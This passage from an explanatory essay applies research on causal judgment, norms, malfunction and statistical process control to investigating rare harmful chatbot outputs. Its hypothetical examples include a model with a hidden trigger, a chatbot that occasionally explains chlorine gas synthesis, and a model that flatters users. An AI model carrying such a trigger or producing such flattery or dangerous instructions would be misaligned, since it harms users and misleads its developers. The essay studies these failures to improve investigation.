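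The difference between the two strengths equals the difference between the two probabilities, here 0.3 − 0.01 = 0.29. When an outcome needs two factors, the less probable one therefore always has the higher strength. If the developer made the model safer, so that it made the harmful choice in only 1 test in 1,000, the choice would have a strength of 0.999 and the connection 0.990, and the choice would now rank as the main cause.

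A factor's score also depends on how normal the other factor is. If careless staff misconfigured the connection in half of all tests, the connection would score 0.65 and the model's choice would score 0.85, up from 0.70, even though the model behaved as before. Experiments have found this effect. In one, Alex wins a game if he tosses heads and rolls a high enough total with two dice. He tosses heads and rolls 12. People were less inclined to say he won because of the coin when he needed more than 11 than when he needed more than 2. The formula gives the coin a score of 0.51 in the first case and 0.99 in the second.

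According to the formula, this effect should be weaker for a factor that is itself abnormal, because P(A) multiplies P(B). In *An interaction effect of norm violations on causal judgment* (2022), Gill, Kominsky and colleagues tested this prediction with 1,000 people for moral norms and 3,000 for norms of proper functioning, and found robust evidence for it.

### When either factor is enough

The preference for abnormal causes reverses when either factor would have produced the outcome alone. Suppose that a confidential file leaks if someone misconfigures a connection or if the model chooses to publish the file, and that both happen. Neither factor was necessary, because the other would have leaked the file anyway, so the necessity of each is 0. Each was enough, so the sufficiency of each is 1. This leaves

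strength of A = P(A)

| | Strength if the outcome needs both | Strength if either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Misconfigured connection (probability 0.01) | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Harmful choice by the model (probability 0.3) | 0.70 | 0.30 |

Now people should be more willing to name the model's choice, which is the more normal of the two. Icard and colleagues knew of no earlier work that had considered this possibility, so it was a demanding test of their formula. They wrote stories about two people called Billy and Suzy. In one, both enter a room and set off a motion detector. In some versions the detector needed two people to set it off, and in others one was enough. Billy was either following the rules or breaking them. A second experiment used unusual and usual events instead of rule-breaking and rule-following. In both, participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the factor in question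 had caused the outcome. The averages were as follows:

| | Outcome needs both | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Billy breaks a rule | 5.61 | 3.25 |
| Billy follows the rules | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| Unusual event | 5.58 | 3.89 |
| Usual event | 4.58 | 4.67 |

The formula predicted the direction of every change but not its size, and the ratings moved by only one or two points. A score of 0.99 therefore predicts only which way people's judgments will shift, and doesn't measure anything in the machine. Icard and colleagues say they are modelling how people think, not what causal strength really is.

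For an incident report, the order of the two scores matters more than their size. An investigator can't predict which factor readers will see as the cause, or recommend a fix, without knowing whether the incident needed both factors or whether either was enough. Repairing one factor would have prevented an incident that needed both, but if either was enough, both would have needed repair.

### Is it just blame?

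To test whether people name the professor only because they blame him, Hitchcock and Knobe gave 3,422 people stories in which someone or something violates a norm but nobody deserves blame. In one, a doctor and a pharmacist must both approve a drug for a patient. The doctor approves it against hospital policy, and the patient recovers, so there is no harm to blame anyone for. People still agreed more that the doctor's decision caused the recovery (3.9 out of 7) than that the pharmacist's did (2.5). In the other story, a machine short-circuits when a red wire and a black wire touch the battery together. Only the black wire is supposed to touch it, and people rated the red wire as more of a cause (4.9) than the black wire (2.7). The 327 participants who taught philosophy or had doctorates in it showed the same pattern in both stories, so the preference isn't just due to a lack of training.

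The psychologists Jana Samland and Michael Waldmann defended a version of the blame view in 2016. They argued that "cause" can mean either that something contributed to an outcome or that someone is morally responsible for it. In their experiment, a man named Tom wants his two gardeners to use only fertilizer A, because mixing fertilizers might harm his plants. Alex uses A, Benni uses B, and the plants that both of them tend dry up. People tended to name Benni as the cause, but they didn't show the same preference for fertilizer B when asked about the chemicals. They were also less inclined to name Benni if he hadn't known about Tom's instruction. We would expect these results if people take a question about a person to be about responsibility.

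Phillips and Kominsky (2017), in *Causation and norms of proper functioning*, repeated this experiment and also asked whether it was relevant to consider how each gardener or fertilizer could have acted differently. The answers followed a similar pattern to the causal judgments. People found it relevant to consider Benni acting differently, but not the fertilizer, since the fertilizer hadn't violated any norm.

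Phillips and Kominsky also looked at what happens when a tool does violate a norm. In their story, a university department has a vending machine with levers for pencils and erasers. The eraser lever often malfunctions and gives out a broken pencil as well. An assistant pulls the black lever and takes a pencil. Professor Smith, who is new and doesn't know about the fault, pulls the red one. Later a student needs a pencil for a test and can't get one. In one version, professors may not take pencils and Smith knowingly breaks the rule. In another, Smith breaks no rule, but the red lever is the faulty one.

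When Smith broke the rule, people picked him over the assistant as the cause, but they didn't similarly pick his lever over the other lever. When the lever was faulty, they picked it over the working one but had no similar preference for Smith. A lever can't be morally responsible for anything, so Samland and Waldmann's second meaning doesn't explain the preference for the faulty one. Rarity doesn't explain it either, because the lever malfunctioned often and participants knew it. People can therefore pick out a tool as the cause because it doesn't work as it should, even when they expect it to fail.

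In a further experiment, people read the version in which nobody broke a rule and both levers worked. Those who first described how Smith might not have taken a pencil rated their agreement that he caused the problem at 33 out of 100 on average, compared with 18 for those who only summarized the story. Describing how the lever might have worked differently raised its rating from 9 to 20. Thinking about an alternative therefore made people more inclined to see a cause, although all these ratings were still on the side of disagreement. *Immoral Professors and Malfunctioning Tools* (Kominsky and Phillips, 2019) reports four experiments with similar results. In one of them, malfunctions affected judgments about tools in much the same way as immoral acts affected judgments about people.

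The philosopher Justin Sytsma has weakened the argument from tools. In six studies of the wire story with 1,492 participants, people also said that the red wire was responsible and to blame. They seemed to use these words for any norm violation, not only moral wrongs. A broader version of the blame view, in which "responsible" can apply to a wire, could therefore explain the results for wires and levers.

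The reversal in Icard and colleagues' experiments is harder for any blame view to explain. When one person was enough to set off the motion detector, Billy seemed less of a cause if he had broken a rule, although blame should have made him seem more of one. But blame may still play some part. When the outcome needed both Billy and Suzy, breaking a rule raised Billy's causal rating least in the one story with a good outcome, perhaps because people don't like to give wrongdoers credit. Icard and colleagues accept that more than one process may be involved.

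### Do causes need defaults?

Thomas Blanchard and Jonathan Schaffer raise a different objection in "Cause without Default". They accept that people find some alternatives more relevant than others, but argue that this belongs to the psychology of causal judgment and that a theory of causation itself does not need defaults, meaning assumptions about what is normal. When structural equations give the wrong result, they think we should look for better equations.

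Halpern and Hitchcock show how this can work in their own paper. In the bodyguard story, they add a variable for whether the antidote neutralizes any poison. It neutralized none, because there was no poison. With this variable in the equations, the antidote no longer counts as a cause of the victim's survival, and nobody has to decide how normal it is to put poison or antidote in coffee.

Even with better equations, oxygen still counts as a cause of a fire, because the fire depended on it. Blanchard and Schaffer can reply that oxygen is a cause and people just don't bother to mention it. Halpern and Hitchcock think the ordinary idea of a cause is itself selective. They note that both sides accept that there is an objective structure and that people's interests influence what gets selected from it, and disagree only about whether the word "cause" refers to the structure or the selection.

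An investigator can work in much the same way on either view. But Blanchard and Schaffer's objection suggests checking, step by step, whether a filter or a prompt affected the output at all before arguing about whether it was abnormal.

The details of the formal accounts are also disputed. *Following the FAD* presents evidence that Halpern and Hitchcock's theory doesn't match ordinary judgments in several variations on a simple story, and proposes to repair it by treating people's causal judgments as judgments about responsibility. Quillien and Lucas (2023), in *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection*, keep the idea that people judge causes by simulating other ways things could have happened. According to *Plural Causes*, people sometimes pick out more than one factor as especially important, so readers of an incident report may accept "a misconfigured connection together with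 a harmful choice by the model" as the cause.

### From talking about causes to looking for them

Hitchcock and Knobe also argue that people are right to pick out the abnormal factor as the cause, because it is usually the best one to change. A student who gets an F could have avoided it if a lion had eaten her teacher or if she had drunk less the night before, but only the second thought can help her avoid another F.

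They give three reasons for changing what is abnormal. First, the change is more likely to work in other situations. Suppose a journal sends a paper to a reviewer who rejects anything that uses the word "and" more than three times on a page. The author could have prevented the rejection by writing without "and", but this would be pointless with almost any other reviewer, whereas choosing a normal reviewer would work nearly every time. Second, it is better to stop the professor, who is breaking a rule by taking pens, than to stop the assistant, who is entitled to them. Third, people design systems on the assumption that each part does its own job. If Lauren forgets to oil a machine, a factory could have Jane do it instead, but Jane's own work might suffer, so it is simpler to get Lauren to do it.

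These reasons apply well to model B, because its trigger is abnormal and blocking it does not affect other conversations. In the security test, they favour repairing the connection, which would also restore the test to its intended design.

But the choice of cause depends on which situations the investigator treats as normal. A misconfigured internet connection is rare in a sealed test, though a connection may be normal once the company releases the model to customers. If the probability of a connection is 1, the formula gives the connection a score of 0.3 and the model's harmful choice a score of 1. An investigator who names the connection as the root cause may be right about the test but still leave customers with a model that makes the harmful choice 30 per cent of the time.

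*Invariance and Causation by Absence* (2021) contrasts Hitchcock and Knobe's view with the idea that causal judgments are meant to identify relationships that also hold in other circumstances, and so help with prediction. On this view, people favour causes that keep having their effect when background conditions change, and normality plays a much smaller role. This gives a developer about to release a model a good reason to ask what the harmful choice would have led to outside the test.

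The preference for abnormal factors is most misleading for model A, which has no trigger. When it gives a harmful output, the only abnormal factor is an unlikely draw, such as "Sure" rather than "Sorry". If P is 1 for the prompt and 0.0001 for the draw, and the output needed both, the formula gives the draw a score of 1 and the prompt a score of 0.0001, so people will name the draw as the cause. But replacing that draw with a more normal one isn't a useful plan for the future, because the software already draws "Sorry" 9,999 times in 10,000.

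Hitchcock and Knobe acknowledge that the way people select causes won't always lead them to the best thing to change. For model A, the best things to change are the training and the temperature, which are as normal as the oxygen in the air. An investigator who looks only for what was unusual about the harmful conversation will miss them.

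## By which standard is a rare harmful output abnormal?

People name the abnormal factor as the cause, but an output can be abnormal by one standard and normal by another. One example is the chatbot that explained how to make chlorine gas after refusing 99,999 times.

A *statistical norm* is a standard based on what usually happens. The explanation is very unusual among the chatbot's answers to this request, but a day of service that includes one may be ordinary. If users send a million requests of this kind a day, about ten will get the explanation, and a day when none do would come about once in 60 years.

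A *prescriptive norm* is a standard for what ought to happen, such as a rule, a moral requirement or a developer's written specification. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents on how their models should behave. If such a document forbids instructions for making poison gas, an output that contains them breaks the rule, whether the model produces such outputs rarely or every time. The models may not meet the standard these documents set. OpenAI acknowledged in a 2025 version of its Model Spec that its models did not yet fully follow it.

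A *functional norm* is a standard based on what a thing is for, and a *malfunction* is a failure to meet it. A heart that can't pump blood malfunctions, even though it breaks no one's rules. Whether the chlorine explanation is a malfunction depends on what the chatbot is for. That is harder to establish than how often the chatbot fails or what its developer has written.

Someone who says "we expected this" and someone who says "this should never happen" can therefore both be right about the same output.

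### The average and the ideal

The everyday word "normal" doesn't keep these standards apart. Bear and Knobe, in *Normality*, asked 92 people about 20 quantities, such as how much television a person watches in a day. About a third of the participants estimated the average amount, a third gave the ideal amount, and the rest said what amount was normal. Some of their mean answers were:

| | Average | Ideal | Normal |
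|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of television a day | 4.00 | 2.34 | 3.03 |
| Computer crashes a month | 4.78 | 0.50 | 1.60 |
| Percentage of students who cheat in an exam | 34.64 | 3.50 | 15.97 |
| Money cheated on taxes | 604.56 | 136.45 | 636.60 |

People thought that computers crash nearly five times a month, yet they called one or two crashes normal. The amount people called normal fell between the average and the ideal for 14 of the 20 quantities. Tax was one of the six exceptions, and three of the six appeared again when the researchers repeated the study with more people. Something besides the average and the ideal must therefore influence what people call normal.

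In another experiment, 302 people looked at pictures of 100 "stagnars", an invented hunting tool, for a second each. Each picture had a grade from A to F for how well that stagnar worked. Bear and Knobe varied both the typical length and the best length. When participants then adjusted a picture to show a normal stagnar, both lengths affected their choice. Other participants, who were asked to show an average stagnar, did not shift their answers towards the best length. So the people who showed a normal stagnar hadn't just misremembered the average.

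If an incident report calls an output "abnormal", readers can't tell whether the writer means that it was rare, wrong or some mixture of the two. Halpern and Hitchcock's account combines rarity and wrongness in a single ranking of possible worlds. *Combining Probabilistic, Causal, and Normative Reasoning in CP-logic* (Beckers and Vennekens, 2015) proposes modelling them separately. It gives each event a probability for how often it happens and, if a norm applies, a second number for how often it should happen.

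In the story about the missing pens, they suppose that the professor takes a pen 70 per cent of the time and the assistant 80 per cent. The professor should almost never take one, so we might write 0.7 {0.01} for him and plain 0.8 for the assistant. A factor's strength as a cause is then the probability that the outcome would not have happened without it, multiplied by the probability that the factor is absent. Where there is a number in brackets, it replaces the frequency. The receptionist would certainly have had a pen if either person had left the pens alone, so

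professor: 1 × (1 − 0.01) = 0.99

assistant: 1 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.20

With frequencies alone, the professor would score 0.30, which is barely more than the assistant and doesn't fit the large difference that experiments found.

We could write 0.00001 {0} for the chlorine explanation, which is abnormal by both numbers. Keeping two numbers matters more when an output is abnormal by only one of them. Suppose a model flatters users in 40 per cent of conversations, although its developer's rules say that it never should. An investigator looking only at frequency would treat the flattery as part of the background, like the oxygen in a fire. Writing 0.4 {0} also records the rule, so the investigator still considers the flattery as a possible cause.

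### What is a trained model for?

Millikan (1989) argues in *In Defense of Proper Functions* that a thing's function depends on its history. Animals whose hearts pumped blood survived and had offspring with similar hearts. Pumping therefore helps explain why today's hearts exist, which makes it their function, even when a diseased heart can't pump. The philosopher Karen Neander likewise held that a part of an organism malfunctions when it can't do what natural selection favoured it for.

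Christopher Boorse defined an organ's function as what it now typically contributes to survival and reproduction in members of the species of the same age and sex. He considered an organ defective if it works less efficiently than is typical. He objected to theories that define function by evolutionary history, pointing out that William Harvey discovered what the heart does without knowing about natural selection. Millikan replies that her theory is about what functions are, not what people have in mind when they talk about them. A chemist might similarly say that water is H₂O, though people who talked about water didn't always know that.

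Millikan also argues that what is typical doesn't determine a thing's function. Most of an animal's mating displays may fail to attract a mate, but attracting a mate is still their function. How a thing behaves in average conditions doesn't determine its function either. If we threw every mouse except one into outer space, the average conditions for a mouse would be those of outer space, and the remaining mouse would be disposed to explode in those conditions.

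Boorse was writing about organisms, but a similar test for AI would compare a model with others of its kind. If every company's chatbot explained how to make chlorine gas once in 100,000 attempts, none would be defective by this test. A chatbot with that rate would be defective if the others did so only once in a million attempts. A flaw that all models shared would never count as a malfunction, which is a serious weakness when companies train their models in similar ways.

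Historical accounts avoid this problem, but they apply to a model only if its training counts as a kind of selection. Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, argues that Millikan's theory can assign functions to what selection produces within one organism's lifetime, which supports extending such accounts to training. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, argues directly that training qualifies, drawing on the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who holds that a behaviour succeeds if it has the kind of result that helped to establish it in the past. During training, an algorithm adjusts a model's weights in response to feedback, so the feedback determines what counts as success.

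In the first stage of training, the feedback depends only on how well the model predicts the next token. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and few people hear about it. "Warsaw" would still be the most likely way to finish "the capital of Poland is", so a model trained only on prediction would succeed by writing it, even though the answer was now false. In the later stage, people judge whether answers are helpful, honest and harmless, and a model trained on their judgments would fail by giving the same answer.

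By the same reasoning, explaining how to make chlorine gas could be a success for the first model and a failure for the second. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) compares this change of function to the history of Play-Doh, which the paper describes as a wallpaper cleaner that became a toy once children started playing with it.

Human raters don't usually score every answer in training. As Williams explains, developers use the raters' preferences to train a second network, called a reward model, which then scores answers in their place. The reward model may favour something that the raters didn't want, and the raters may have wanted something that the developer's specification forbids. Suppose the reward model gave high scores to detailed answers, including detailed answers to dangerous questions. The verdict on the chlorine explanation would then depend on where the chatbot's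 function comes from:

| Source of the function | What the chatbot is for | Is the explanation a malfunction? |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction of the next token | Producing probable text | Not if it was a likely continuation |
| Reward actually given | Producing the kind of answer that scored well | No |
| Published specification | Following the developer's rules | Yes |

The reward is the best standard for explaining why the model behaves as it does, because the reward changed the weights. If a company publishes its specification after training, the document can't have shaped the model. But the developer's intentions matter too. Millikan points out that a can opener built on an entirely new principle is still a can opener even if it doesn't work, because on her theory a new device can derive its function from its makers' purposes.

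A model can therefore fail at what its developer intended while doing exactly what its training rewarded. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) likewise describes how artefacts in general can malfunction relative to an intention while still operating according to their actual structure. When an investigator finds such a mismatch, the specification can be clear and the weights can be just what the reward would produce, so the investigator should look for the fault in the reward, where companies have found errors.

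The intended purpose can also be flawed. *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* (2026) distinguishes what a system does from the purpose it is meant to serve, and discusses a system for detecting criminality from photographs of faces. The system classifies images, but its categories have no basis in established evidence about crime, so making it more consistent wouldn't solve the problem.

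### Can software malfunction at all?

In *On malfunctioning software*, Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2015) argue that, strictly speaking, software can't malfunction. They distinguish two ways an artefact can go wrong. It *dysfunctions* if it does its job less reliably or less well than we can justifiably expect of its type. For example, a starter motor with a few missing teeth will sometimes fail to start the car. It *misfunctions* if it can do its job but has a harmful side effect it needn't have, like a camera that takes good pictures but overheats and may burn the photographer.

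A single failure isn't enough to show that something is malfunctioning. An anti-aircraft missile in perfect working order can miss its target, and a cheap dart gun that often misses is working properly if it hits as often as other guns of the same type. Similarly, a chatbot that once explains how to make chlorine gas hasn't necessarily lost its ability to refuse harmful requests.

Copies of a program are identical, so no copy can be less reliable than the rest unless something is wrong with the hardware. Suppose a programmer means to multiply two numbers but writes code that adds them. Every copy will add correctly. Floridi and colleagues conclude that the copies are working and that the programmer made a design error. They say the same about a 2008 update to the game EVE Online, which used the name of a file that the operating system needed to start. The update stopped thousands of computers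 from starting, but no copy of it was worse than any other. At most, they allow that a program as a whole can misfunction compared with another that does the same job without the side effect.

Part of this argument also applies to trained models. Copies of a model have the same weights, so a copy that has explained how to make chlorine gas is no less reliable than one that has only ever refused, and replacing it with another copy would not make harmful outputs less likely.

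But Floridi and colleagues also assume that software always satisfies its design, and it is unclear what this would mean for a trained model. The programmer wrote the plus sign and can correct it, but nobody wrote the model's weights or can point to the line that makes a chatbot answer one dangerous request in 100,000. If a model's design is just its weights, then every possible output satisfies the design, and saying that the model is working as designed adds nothing. If its design is what the developer intended, then every harmful answer departs from it.

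In *Can't Software Malfunction?*, De Haas and Houkes (2025) reject the argument even for ordinary software. They think it wrongly assumes that a program is self-contained and that engineers use it to control a machine completely. Modern software is too complex for any technique to find every fault reliably, and many people and processes help run it, so it can perform badly without a hardware failure or a design error. This applies even more to trained models, whose behavior developers control less.

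Floridi and colleagues' idea of an avoidable side effect is more useful for judging a model. They don't count pollution as a misfunction in petrol cars, because engines that burn petrol can't avoid it. They expect this judgment to change as clean cars of similar cost become widely available. Model A's failure rate of 1 in 10,000 may be similarly unavoidable if no equally useful model does better. Once a rival model is just as useful and fails only once in a million conversations, 99 in every 100 of model A's harmful outputs are avoidable, although nobody could identify which ones. A chatbot that refused every request wouldn't be a fair comparison, because it wouldn't do the same job. Model B's failures are already avoidable, because its developer can block the trigger without making the model less useful.

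American product-liability law also separates faults in one item from faults in a whole design. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a 1998 summary of the law by the American Law Institute that has influenced many courts, a product has a manufacturing defect if it "departs from its intended design", even if the maker took all possible care. A cracked bottle that explodes is an example. A product has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product is not reasonably safe without it, as with a range of bottles made with glass that is too thin. A chatbot running on a misconfigured machine resembles the cracked bottle. Model A resembles the thin glass because every copy has the same risk, so the question would be whether its developer could reasonably have made it safer. The comparison is less clear when the developer has published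 a specification, because every copy will sometimes depart from the intended behaviour it describes.

### When a deviation becomes routine

A developer who measures a steady rate of harmful outputs may gradually come to accept it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a similar process at NASA in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) and called it the *normalisation of deviance*.

The space shuttle's booster rockets came in segments, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints against hot gas. The gas was not supposed to damage the rings. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that the gas had eroded one of the rings. They investigated and concluded that the joint would still seal, and the flights continued. When they found erosion after later flights, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted, and as the damage got worse they accepted more. On 28 January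 1986, after an unusually cold night, a joint failed and the shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

Vaughan concluded that engineers and managers had followed NASA's procedures and supported their decisions with tests and calculations, not that managers had knowingly broken the rules to keep to their schedule. In the process, they replaced a prescriptive norm, that gas must not damage the rings, with a statistical one, that damage was acceptable if it resembled earlier damage.

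The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated the accident, criticized one of these calculations. On an earlier flight, the erosion had reached a third of the ring's radius. In a test, a ring had failed only when it was cut one full radius deep, so officials said there was a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that the rings were not designed to erode and that "erosion was a clue that something was wrong."

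Bear and Knobe's work suggests why people make this mistake so easily. If people's idea of what is normal combines what is usual with what is right, learning that something is usual can make it seem right. Bear and Knobe cite a study in which children heard that members of a group always eat orange berries. The children inferred that it would be wrong for a member to eat a different kind.

The view that rare harmful outputs are expected draws carries the same risk. A developer may correctly predict 100 harmful outputs in a million conversations and then, after several months without a scandal, start to treat 100 as the target. Recording two numbers, as Beckers and Vennekens do, makes this harder to do by accident, because new observations can change only the frequency, and someone has to decide to change the number in brackets. There may be good reasons to change it, for example if the only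 way to reduce the rate further is to refuse people who ask which cleaning products they must never mix. The developer can then announce the new limit and defend it.

### Can an investigator choose the cause by choosing the norm?

If people's choice of norm affects what they call the cause, a company might choose whichever norm suits it. Suppose a user breaks a company's terms of service by asking its chatbot how to make chlorine gas, and the chatbot breaks its specification by giving instructions. The resulting harm depends on both the request and the answer. The company can cite its terms of service and call the request the cause, while the user can cite the specification and call the answer the cause.

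Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, accept that such judgments are partly subjective. A traffic engineer asked what caused a serious car accident might name the road's design, an educator the driver's poor training, a sociologist the nearby pub where the driver got drunk, and a psychologist the driver's recent breakup. Halpern and Hitchcock find all these answers reasonable.

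But they don't accept just any answer. The effects of changing a factor are objective, so no choice of norm can turn something that made no difference into a cause. People also have to justify the norms they use, just as a lawyer who blames an accident on faulty brakes has to defend that analysis against the other side.

The norms also leave less room for choice than the objection suggests. Anyone with access to the model can measure how often it fails, training records show what the developer rewarded, and a dated specification shows whether a rule existed before the incident. Investigators still have to choose a norm, but the choice depends largely on what they need to decide. The terms of service matter most when the company is deciding whether to ban the user. To decide how to retrain the chatbot, it should use the specification, because some users will always break the terms of service.

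A company could still write a specification so permissive that hardly any output would break it. Its chatbot could then explain how to make chlorine gas while working as specified. Critics would have to appeal to the law or ordinary morality to argue that the specification was wrong.

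## When is a rare event evidence of a special cause?

Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations a day and gives two harmful answers on an average day. One day it gives four. All four break the developer's rules, but the developer can't tell from that whether anything has changed since the day before. An investigator needs to know when an improbable event is a reason to look for a cause other than chance.

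### Which improbable events need an explanation?

Low probability alone doesn't make an event evidence of a special cause. In *Why Do Certain States Of Affairs Call Out For Explanation?* (2019), the philosopher Dan Baras compares two dice, each rolled ten times. One lands 1642346124 and the other lands 5555555555. If both dice are fair, each sequence had the same probability, about 1 in 60 million. Yet most people would suspect a trick only after the ten fives.

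In *Probability and Evidence* (1982), Paul Horwich explains why rolling ten fives in a row is surprising when rolling 1642346124, which is just as improbable with a fair die, is not. On his account, an event is surprising if it makes us doubt our assumptions about the circumstances that made it seem improbable. This happens when a rival view of the circumstances would make the event very likely and wasn't too implausible to begin with. Loaded dice exist, and one could make ten fives almost certain, but we have no similarly plausible explanation that would make 1642346124 likely.

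Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence, puts numbers on this:

odds on the rival afterwards = odds beforehand × (probability of the event if the rival is true ÷ probability if it is false)

Suppose one die in 10,000 always lands on five and the rest are fair. A die picked at random lands on five ten times in a row. This is about 60 million times as likely with a loaded die as with a fair one, so the odds that the die is loaded go from 9,999 to 1 against to about 6,000 to 1 in favour.

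The rival explanation needs a reasonable probability before the result is seen, called its *prior*, because anyone can invent a hypothesis to fit any result. Baras imagines a magician who controls the die and likes the sequence 1642346124, which would make that sequence certain. But suppose the chance that some magician is at work is 1 in 10,000, and he could equally well have liked any of the 60 million possible sequences. The prior for a magician who likes this one is then about 1 in 600 billion, and after the rolls the chance that a magician is at work is still 1 in 10,000. An investigator can likewise imagine a hidden trigger that matches a user's exact words and would have produced exactly the output observed. If the investigator chose the trigger to fit the output, the fit is not evidence for the trigger.

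Baras doubts that Horwich's answer captures what people mean when they say that an event "calls for explanation". The sequence 3535353535 seems to need an explanation as much as ten fives do, although nobody can load a die to alternate. If only rival explanations to chance with a non-negligible prior probability count, Bayes' theorem already gives us a reason to believe the rival, and the idea that some events are special in themselves adds nothing. If rivals with a negligible prior count too, we get the absurd result that merely thinking of a demon who loves the sequence 613251436253 gives us a reason to think that this sequence wasn't chance.

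In his 2022 book *Calling for Explanation*, Baras concludes that we should drop the idea that some facts call for explanation, and rely on Bayes' theorem and past experience instead. For example, we know from experience that natural constraints and human tricks often produce simple patterns. Bhogal (2024), in a review of the book, isn't convinced. As far as Bhogal knows, every simple pattern of coin tosses he has seen was due to chance. He also suspects the reasoning is circular, because scientists may have decided that past patterns had explanations partly because the patterns looked striking. Baras himself raises a harder case. If physicists found a beautiful poem on every subatomic particle, everyone would want an explanation, though nobody has any experience that bears on the possible causes. Baras admits that he has no full account of such cases.

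The dispute matters when an investigator has no rival hypothesis yet. Suppose three unrelated users receive the same long harmful paragraph, word for word, in answer to different questions. An investigator could reasonably open an inquiry before anyone had thought of a fault that could cause this. Baras's 2019 paper allows for this, because we can sometimes be justified in expecting to find a good rival hypothesis.

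How surprised people feel is a poor guide to whether a rare event has a special cause. In *A Surprise for Horwich* (2012), the philosopher David Harker objects that Horwich's definition leaves out important features of surprise. If we had proof that a die was fair, ten fives would still amaze us, perhaps even more. Baras replies that we would be amazed but should still attribute the fives to chance. A vile answer from a chatbot can shock everyone who reads it and still be expected from the chatbot's known failure rate. And a fault that has caused the same small error every day for a year may surprise nobody.

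### Coincidences and clusters

In 1986 a woman won the New Jersey lottery for the second time in four months, and a newspaper put the odds at 1 in 17 trillion. That was the chance that one particular person would win twice with one ticket for each draw. Millions of people buy lottery tickets, many of them every week, and two statisticians calculated that the chance of a double winner somewhere in the United States within seven years was better than even. Two other statisticians, Persi Diaconis and Frederick Mosteller, discussed the case in a 1989 paper on coincidences, which Singal (2004) describes in *Coincidences*. They called the general principle the "law of truly large numbers", which says that with a big enough sample, any outrageous thing is likely to happen.

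The Nautilus article *Chasing Coincidences* describes what Diaconis calls the "blade of grass paradox". If you reach down in a meadow and touch a blade of grass, your chance of touching that particular blade was tiny, but you were bound to touch one. The tiny probability is evidence of a special cause only if you picked out the blade in advance.

A cluster of events can have a special cause or arise by chance. Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2007), in *From mere coincidences to meaningful discoveries*, ask how a sense of coincidence can lead to both great discoveries and superstition, and London provides an example of each. In 1854 the physician John Snow noticed that cholera deaths were concentrated around a water pump in Soho. He had argued for years that dirty water spread the disease, so he already had a plausible explanation other than chance. During the Second World War, many Londoners believed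 that German flying bombs were hitting some districts on purpose. The actuary R. D. Clarke later divided part of south London into 576 equal squares and counted 537 hits. He found 229 squares with no hits and 93 with two, close to the roughly 227 and 99 expected if the bombs had fallen at random.

An investigator can make unrelated events look like a cluster by choosing how to group them after seeing the data. Suppose a day's only two harmful outputs both went to people using the same add-on, one of 100 that are equally popular. The probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 10,000 if the investigator named that add-on beforehand, but 1 in 100 if a match on any add-on would have counted. The probability is higher still if a shared country, hour or document type would also have counted. With 50 unrelated ways of sorting conversations into 100 equal groups, the chance that two outputs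 share at least one group is about 40 per cent.

The add-on is still worth investigating because it may well contain a trigger. OpenAI found a similarly uneven spread when it traced its models' mentions of goblins. But the investigator needs to test the add-on on new outputs, not the ones that raised the suspicion. If three or more of the next ten harmful outputs also come from the add-on's users, chance is a poor explanation, because it would produce that result only about once in 9,000 such tests.

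### Common causes and special causes

Manufacturers faced the same problem before AI developers did. In *Economic Control of Quality of Manufactured Product* (1931), Walter Shewhart of Bell Telephone Laboratories asked how much of the variation in a product a manufacturer should leave to chance. He invited readers to write the letter *a* over and over. Nobody can make them identical, because the paper, the pencil and the hand all vary, but each person's letters stay within a recognizable range. Shewhart called a process controlled if past experience lets us predict, within limits, how it will vary.

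He said that such variation came from *chance causes*, which exist but are unknown. He called the causes that engineers could find and remove *assignable causes*. W. Edwards Deming, who taught these ideas to managers, called the two kinds *common causes* and *special causes*, which are now the more widely used terms. A common cause is built into a stable process and produces failures at a steady rate. A special cause lies outside the stable process, or is present in only part of it, and raises the failure rate. The training that gives model A its risk of 1 in 10,000 in every conversation is a common cause, and model B's trigger is a special cause.

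To tell whether a special cause is at work, Shewhart plotted results over time on a *control chart* and drew limits around the average. If p is the average share of defective items and n is the number inspected each month, his limits are

p ± 3 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

The square root is the standard deviation, which measures how much the share would typically vary from month to month if p stayed the same. A result more than three standard deviations from the average is a signal to look for a special cause.

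Shewhart applied this to a year of inspections of two kinds of telephone equipment. Their worst months were almost equally bad:

| | Type A, May | Type B, February |
|---|---|---|
| Items inspected | 498 | 99 |
| Defective items | 15 | 3 |
| Share defective | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Upper limit for the year | 2.5% | 3.3% |

Type A's share of defects was over its limit in May and October, and engineers later found at least some of the causes. Type B's share stayed within its limits all year. Inspectors checked far fewer Type B items, so that share could vary more by chance.

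Shewhart thought the choice of limits had to be justified by evidence that they worked, because statistical theory couldn't justify it. In a study of about 30 telephone parts, engineers looked for causes whenever the results went outside the limits. Between 1923–24 and 1926, the share of results in control rose from 68 to 84 per cent and the average share of defects fell from 1.4 to 0.8 per cent. In another case, engineers measured the electrical resistance of a new insulating material 204 times and found several averages outside the limits. After they removed some causes and measured again, every average was within the limits, and much further research found no other causes to remove.

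A special cause can produce a result within the limits. *Deming's Quality Experiments Revisited* (Olsen, 2007) describes a lesson in which business students count the red sweets, which represent defects, in small bags of M&M's. Olsen secretly gives three students larger bags, which are a special cause. In one class in 2003, only one of the three larger bags had a count above the upper limit.

Model B's total count varies just as model A's does, so a chart of totals would not reveal model B's trigger. Shewhart addressed this problem by dividing the data into what he called rational subgroups, which are groups that there is some reason to think might have different causes. For a chatbot, these could be versions of the model, groups of servers, or add-ons. Choosing the subgroups before looking at the failures also prevents the investigator from defining a subgroup to fit a cluster that arose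 by chance.

### The funnel experiment

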